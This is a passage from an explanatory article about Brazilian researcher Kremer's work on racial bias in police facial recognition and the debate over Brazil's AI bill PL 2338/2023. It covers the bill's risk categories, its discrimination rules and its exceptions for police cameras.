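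Developers' race may still matter indirectly, if it affects whose faces they think to collect and which failures they notice. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years the standard test for facial recognition software, was 83.5% white and 77.5% male. A company could get an excellent score on it without discovering that its product failed on Black women.

Kremer's explanation also does not fit the Brazilian market very well. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that Chinese companies were behind many of the projects in the north-east, which includes Bahia. In the same interview with Ricci and Torres, Kremer gave a better explanation, that Brazil imports systems from the global North and uses them on different faces in a different society. If "North" includes China, this covers both Chinese and American suppliers, and a police force could test it by trying the software on a representative set of Brazilian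 faces before buying it.

The technology has improved a great deal since those experiments, but Nunes maintains that the bias persists. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a September 2025 presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, he referred to studies from that year without naming them. The size of the gap in the systems Brazilian police use remains unknown.

Closing that gap would not remove Kremer's main objection either. She told her interviewers that even when the technology misses its target, it hits someone from a well-defined group. She also said that the technology exposes trans people to violence by calling their gender identity into question. In her thesis, she follows Fanon in arguing that the absence of intent to harm Black people can itself be humiliating, because it shows how easily others classify and confine them.

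### What the police gain

Police and governments have embraced the technology despite these problems. In 2019, 37 cities in 16 states used it. By December 2023, CESeC's monitoring project, O Panóptico, had counted about 200 public security projects (Brasil de Fato, 2023). CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025) counted 337, with 81 million people potentially under surveillance. In September 2025, Nunes gave the Chamber figures of 442 projects and 87 million people, about four in ten Brazilians. Some of this growth may come from more thorough counting, and the population figures do not show how many people's faces have been scanned.

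Officials defend the cameras as effective against crime. Rui Costa, then governor of Bahia, said in 2019 that he was very happy with the first results and wanted to expand the programme. Bahia has since reported 1,750 arrests in six years, more than any other state that released figures, according to Biometric Update. Supporters there also credit the system with finding missing people quickly and making police encounters less deadly. In Rio, public transport companies have given the military police access to more than 1,000 cameras, as Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades* reported.

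*Facial Recognition*, an article in the journal of the Goiás public security department, found that the rate at which police captured fugitives was 309 times higher with facial recognition than with traditional stops. Some advantage is to be expected, since ordinary patrols stop people without knowing whether they are wanted, while the cameras only pick out faces that resemble somebody on a list. A police force that wants to serve old warrants with few officers would still find the technology useful. The article concludes that the technology, the databases and the way officers are deployed all need improvement.

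But catching more fugitives does not necessarily reduce crime. More than half of Bahia's arrests were for minor matters, such as theft and unpaid child support. Nunes told the Chamber about a study of Smart Sampa, São Paulo's municipal camera programme, which costs 10 million reais a month. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare changes in crime with and without the cameras, and found no significant effect. Nunes also said that some towns in Bahia received facial recognition when fewer than 5% of their homes had basic sanitation.

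These figures need some care, because CESeC is both the main source of independent data on the subject and a campaigner for a ban. The police have an interest in the opposite conclusion, but most forces have so far chosen not to publish the data that could prove CESeC wrong.

### The gap in the data protection law

The LGPD treats biometric data as sensitive, but it exempts data that the state processes solely for public security, national defence or criminal investigation. A separate law is meant to fill this gap, and it must require proportionate measures and respect due process. The Chamber of Deputies set up a commission of jurists in November 2019 to draft that law, and Kremer mentioned in 2022 that a bill was under discussion. In 2025 INCLO still described police facial recognition in Brazil as entirely unregulated.

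Police forces have filled the gap with their own rules. For instance, the Secretaria da Segurança Pública da Bahia's *Portaria Nº 291 de 12 de dezembro de 2024* (2024) covers how the force responds when a camera matches someone with an open arrest warrant. Such an order may improve procedure, but a state secretary can change it without legislative approval.

Because of this gap, the woman in Copacabana cannot simply rely on the LGPD's ordinary rules to learn how the system matched her or to have the decision reviewed. She can sue the state, but only after the harm is done. Kremer told Ricci and Torres that the gap in the law had allowed police to adopt the technology without measuring its risks, especially for marginalised groups.

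### Kremer and the campaign for a ban

Many Brazilian organisations want to ban facial recognition, not just regulate it. A group including CESeC, Coding Rights, the consumer institute Idec and MediaLab UFRJ drafted a model bill to ban it in states and cities, Nunes told Brasil de Fato. The campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights") demands a total ban in public security. In June 2022 the Senate's commission of jurists on AI received an open letter with the same demand, the *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais*. Its signatories objected that the technology can track people wherever they go and make them afraid to speak freely, a problem that more accurate software would make worse.

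Kremer's own position is more cautious, at least in what she said that December. She told Ricci and Torres that she was criticizing the misuse of facial recognition, not the technology itself. When they asked about PL 385/2022, a bill to ban public authorities in the state of São Paulo from using the technology, she neither supported nor opposed it. She described the lack of regulation and said that mass surveillance encouraged a politics that placed policing above fundamental rights. In that climate, she found it hard to imagine such bills achieving much for society as a whole.

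In the same month, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) published a guide for jurists supporting the Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira campaign and its demand for a total ban. Kremer's work in the coalition is not enough to attribute this demand to her. It is unclear whether she has since come to support a ban.

Kremer's thesis could be read as an argument for a ban. If police surveillance has controlled Black people since slavery, it is hard to call facial recognition's role in that control a misuse. This reading conflicts less with her remark about the technology itself if she meant to include private uses, such as unlocking an app, which she had just mentioned. She also notes in the thesis, with apparent approval, that IBM, Microsoft and Amazon announced in 2020 that they would stop supplying facial recognition to American police until there was proper regulation. That supports a moratorium, which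 is compatible with both her caution and her distrust of the police.

Lemos proposes a middle course. Police would have to test the software on different demographic groups and publish the results before buying it, an independent national body would supervise its use, and the law would forbid its use at protests. These rules could have kept police from using a poor system in Copacabana. But they would do little about a watchlist on which Black people are overrepresented, unless the national body could also examine who is on it and why.

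## Brazil's AI bill and her part in the debate

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, could close part of the gap the LGPD leaves around police cameras. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not yet agreed on a text. Kremer's main recorded contribution came in May 2022, a year before the bill existed, when she testified to the jurists who drafted it.

### From the jurists to the Chamber

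In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists, led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, to draft a replacement for three earlier AI bills. The jurists finished that December, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced their draft as PL 2338/2023 the following May.

A temporary Senate committee then rewrote the bill, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who prepares the committee's version. Google, Meta and the industry confederation CNI resisted the bill, as Brasil de Fato reported shortly before the vote. The committee approved its version on 5 December 2024 (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*), and the full Senate passed it five days later. Brasil de Fato (2024) counted almost 200 amendments and reported that the parties had reached a deal before the committee voted. Senators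 were still submitting amendments on the last day, when the numbering in the Senado Federal record reached 244.

The president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, created a special committee in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur (Congresso em Foco, 2025). It held 12 hearings between May and September and expected to publish its final report in December, according to *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025). But Ribeiro was still writing the report in June 2026, according to *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (Correio do Povo, 2026).

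Motta postponed the vote that month and wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. He wanted one because any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate, which has the final say on them. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Only the Senate had passed a version by then.

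### How the bill works

The Senate text sorts AI systems by risk. Article 13 bans those in the excessive-risk category, including systems for manipulating people into harmful behaviour or producing child sexual abuse material. It also bans using AI to predict from a person's character or past conduct whether they will commit a crime. Public authorities may not make access to services depend on a universal score of people's social behaviour if the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate".

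Article 14 lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who qualifies for essential services. These are legal, but whoever develops or uses such a system must assess its impact on people's rights, and the people affected can demand an explanation. Operators of most other systems need only tell people that they are dealing with AI, protect their data and not discriminate against them. The ANPD, the data protection agency, would coordinate the regulators of individual sectors.

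The rules for a system therefore depend on its risk class, but Article 12 of the Senate text makes the preliminary risk assessment optional. A company that skips the assessment may not find out that its system is high-risk, or even illegal. In a technical note of March 2026, CGI.br called this contradictory and asked the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory, with a simpler version for small firms. Renan Gaya, an official at the federal ministry of management, had made a similar request at a Chamber hearing in September 2025. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) summarised the hearing for the deputies in *Informação Técnica*.

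The text also contradicts itself on crime prediction. Article 13 bans it, but Article 14 lists predicting offences from personal profiles as a high-risk use, which would make it legal under certain conditions. CGI.br wants the Article 14 provision deleted. If the Chamber keeps both, a company selling such software to the police will cite Article 14.

### Discrimination without intent

The jurists' main rule on discrimination, Article 12 of the 2023 text, prohibited AI systems that could lead to direct or indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination included disproportionate effects on people of a particular race, and criteria that looked neutral but disadvantaged a vulnerable group. An operator could still treat groups differently for a demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate purpose. The Senate text renumbers the articles but keeps non-discrimination as a principle and a right, and it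 also covers indirect discrimination.

This suits Kremer's argument better than the LGPD's ban on discriminatory purposes, because it covers results as well. The hypothetical lender that rejects everyone from one district could break the rule without recording anyone's race. The lender would answer that defaults in the district justify its policy. A court would then decide whether that was enough, and it might ask whether the lender could have predicted repayment nearly as well without using applicants' addresses.

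The applicants would first have to discover the pattern, and the Senate's changes to the bill would make that harder. The 2023 text classed credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate text leaves it off the list. Borrowers would keep the right not to suffer discrimination and their existing rights under the LGPD, but credit bureaux would not have the duties that could reveal discrimination. CGI.br proposes classing credit scoring as high-risk whenever AI plays a decisive part in it.

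The committee's note cites Kremer's 2022 chapter on gender and race in credit scoring, and a chapter by another researcher, as evidence that using location and postcodes can lead to racial discrimination. Kremer was a member of CGI.br at the time, but the note lists no individual authors, and the citation does not show that she drafted the proposal or spoke for it.

### The rule on facial recognition

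The jurists had been strict about live facial recognition. Under Article 15 of the 2023 text, police could continuously identify people at a distance in public places only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it for an individual case. Even then, they could do so only to investigate crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, find victims or missing people, or deal with a crime in progress. Brazil had no such federal law, so the article would have worked much like a moratorium.

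The Senate text looks stricter, because it puts live biometric identification in public among the banned uses. But it then makes four exceptions:

- criminal investigations and trials, with a judge's prior approval, if there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other way to obtain the proof and the offence is not a minor one;
- searches for victims and missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
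- crimes in progress that carry a prison sentence of more than two years, provided the police inform a judge immediately;
- recapturing escaped defendants and carrying out arrest warrants or other restrictions that a court has ordered.

The last exception matters most because Brazilian police often use the cameras to look for people with open warrants. It would give a legal basis to this practice, which the 2023 text would have stopped until Congress passed a separate law. It would probably also have covered the operation in which Rio's police stopped the wrong woman in Copacabana.

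To find one person whose arrest a judge has ordered, the system has to scan everyone who walks past. This weakens the best defence of this exception, which is that the camera only helps to carry out the judge's order. CGI.br makes a similar objection to all four exceptions. Police cannot switch a camera on only for a crime in progress, because they would have to know in advance when it would happen. The committee also cites Buenos Aires, where the authorities introduced a system to look for about 40,000 fugitives and used it to obtain personal information on some 10 million people. According to CESeC figures in the note, Brazil had 495 active facial recognition projects in public security by December 2025.

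CGI.br also found that the Senate text does not explicitly class the permitted police uses as high-risk, so a police force that relied on an exception might avoid the duty to assess the system's impact. This defect would be easier to fix, because deputies who want to keep the cameras could correct it without giving up any exceptions.

The committee goes further and wants to delete all four exceptions, but its own wording would let regulators create new ones for policing, criminal prosecution and missing people. The regulators would have to consult the public first, and a specific law would have to govern the exceptions and guarantee judicial control and human review. The committee's proposal is closer to the jurists' original rule than to a total ban.

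In its August 2023 note on the bill, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023), which supports a total ban, warned about wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition errors and about discrimination in credit. The coalition, the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira and four other groups then sent Gomes a letter with joint proposals on his first draft (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024). There is no record that Kremer contributed to either document.

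Some legal scholars doubt that regulation can solve algorithmic discrimination. Negri and Winter argue in *Falhas da regulamentação da inteligência artificial no combate à discriminação algorítmica* that police and courts still cannot use facial recognition without demographic bias.

### What Kremer told the jurists

Kremer testified on 12 May 2022, in a session on transparency, human review and the correction of bias. The transcript is in Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). She appeared as an IDP professor and a member of Coding Rights, an organisation that works on technology and human rights, and presented its research in part of her testimony.

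Before discussing how to correct bias, Kremer raised a question from Coding Rights about whether Brazil really wants certain AI technologies in the public sector. The organisation had sent information requests to 45 federal ministries and agencies, and 23 of them had said by October 2021 that they were using or testing AI. Kremer said little or nothing was known about whether anyone had analysed the possible harm.

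Her main example was Projeto Horus, which Microsoft and the Argentine province of Salta began testing in 2015 to predict teenage pregnancy. It used data on more than 12,000 girls and women aged 10 to 19, including their ethnicity, their neighbourhood and whether they had hot water at home. Its makers promised to predict with 86% accuracy which girls would become pregnant five or six years later. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found inflated results and gross statistical errors. The system still reached Brazil in 2019, and Campina Grande, in Paraíba, was the first city to test it. When Coding Rights asked about its margins of error, the Ministry of Citizenship had no information.

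Kremer objected that the data came only from girls and women in social programmes, as if boys had nothing to do with pregnancy and richer girls never became pregnant. Better data might have answered this objection, but she also argued that bias is hard to remove with technical fixes because it can enter at several stages of development. She said that people should sometimes ask whether a system ought to exist before trying to make it fairer.

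The Senate text settles that question only for the uses it bans. It would probably not ban Horus, which did not predict crime and was not a universal score. Horus might count as high-risk if its predictions affected access to essential services, but perhaps not if they only alerted a social worker. An impact assessment could have exposed the poor data, but would not necessarily have made the city explain why it needed to predict girls' pregnancies.

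Kremer came closer to a drafting proposal when the moderator asked what an AI law was for. She answered that its purpose was to reduce risk, and that legislators should consider how grave the harm could be as well as the degree of risk. She mentioned threats to life and to physical and psychological integrity, and gave police facial recognition as an example. The distinction is useful because film recommendations are often wrong without doing damage, while a false police match may be rare but can end with an officer pointing a gun at someone. Bruno Miragem, a consumer law specialist on the same panel, built on her point by suggesting a stronger duty of review where the possible harm was graver.

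Article 14 of the Senate text partly matches her position by making both the probability and the gravity of harm relevant to whether a use is high-risk. This does not prove that she influenced the wording, since risk regulation commonly combines the two.

She also warned the jurists against treating the AI law as an extension of the LGPD. In her view, the LGPD allows the processing of any kind of data and aims to give people control over their information. She overstated this a little, because the LGPD prohibits processing for discriminatory purposes. But a data protection law is poorly suited to deciding whether a city should predict pregnancies. The bill goes further than the LGPD by banning some uses regardless of the data they rely on.

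On facial recognition, Kremer reminded the commission that Oakland, San Francisco and Minneapolis had adopted bans and that European data protection authorities had called for a ban in public spaces. She said the jurists perhaps needed to take this into account, but she did not directly ask for a ban. She was similarly cautious in the interview with Ricci and Torres seven months later. Even so, the Senate's exceptions are hard to reconcile with the weight she wanted to give to grave harm. She had also meant to discuss human review of automated decisions with the commission, but ran out of time.

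Rodrigues and colleagues do not list Kremer among the speakers at the Chamber's 2025 hearings. Their study leaves out the regional seminars that began that October.

### The case for lighter rules

Companies and their associations had the largest share of speakers at those hearings, 33.1%, compared with 21.6% for civil society. The second figure overstates civil society's share because Rodrigues and colleagues include the associations of record companies and book publishers in it. Their list of speakers by sector includes no police force, although the exceptions for warrants and crimes in progress already give the police much of what they could want.

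Businesses mostly objected to uncertainty. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, advised companies to keep following the bill because its text could still change. At the September hearing, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM complained that terms such as "harmful potential" were too open to interpretation, and he asked for scales of severity or probability. Kremer would have little reason to object to a severity scale in principle, but she and IBM would probably disagree about where police cameras should rank on it.

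Goudinho's argument about responsibility is harder to answer. A company may offer a language model that one customer uses in a shop and another for medical diagnosis, and only the customer controls the final risk. He wanted developers to give customers the information they need to assess that risk properly, and did not ask for developers to be exempt. His position seems reasonable, provided the information includes how well the system works for different groups.

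He also proposed a "safe harbour", under which the law would presume that a company complied if it followed international technical standards. This would be risky for the people Kremer is concerned about, since a product can pass a standard test using mostly white faces and still fail on Black women. A safe harbour would be acceptable only if the standards required separate test results by race and sex.

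Marcos Ferrari, who heads the telecoms association Conexis, asked the deputies to exempt the whole telecoms sector, arguing that using AI to manage a network does not affect anyone's fundamental rights. That may well be true of routing traffic, but the sector includes companies that also decide whom to accept as customers.

The federal government has defended the Senate text against the charge that it stifles innovation. Marina Pita, an official in the president's communications secretariat, described the bill as flexible and suited to Brazil in her slides for the Chamber, *PL 2338/2023 Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*. She pointed out that it makes allowances for small companies. CGI.br adds that systems outside the high-risk and general-purpose categories would have few obligations, some of which already exist in other laws.

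Views within the government differ, however. Gaya, who wanted compulsory risk assessments, also wanted to narrow the high-risk category for essential services to systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and determine the final decision. This would spare public bodies a lot of paperwork for harmless tools. It would also make it easier to exempt a system like Horus from the stricter rules, because an official would still decide what to do about each girl the system flagged.
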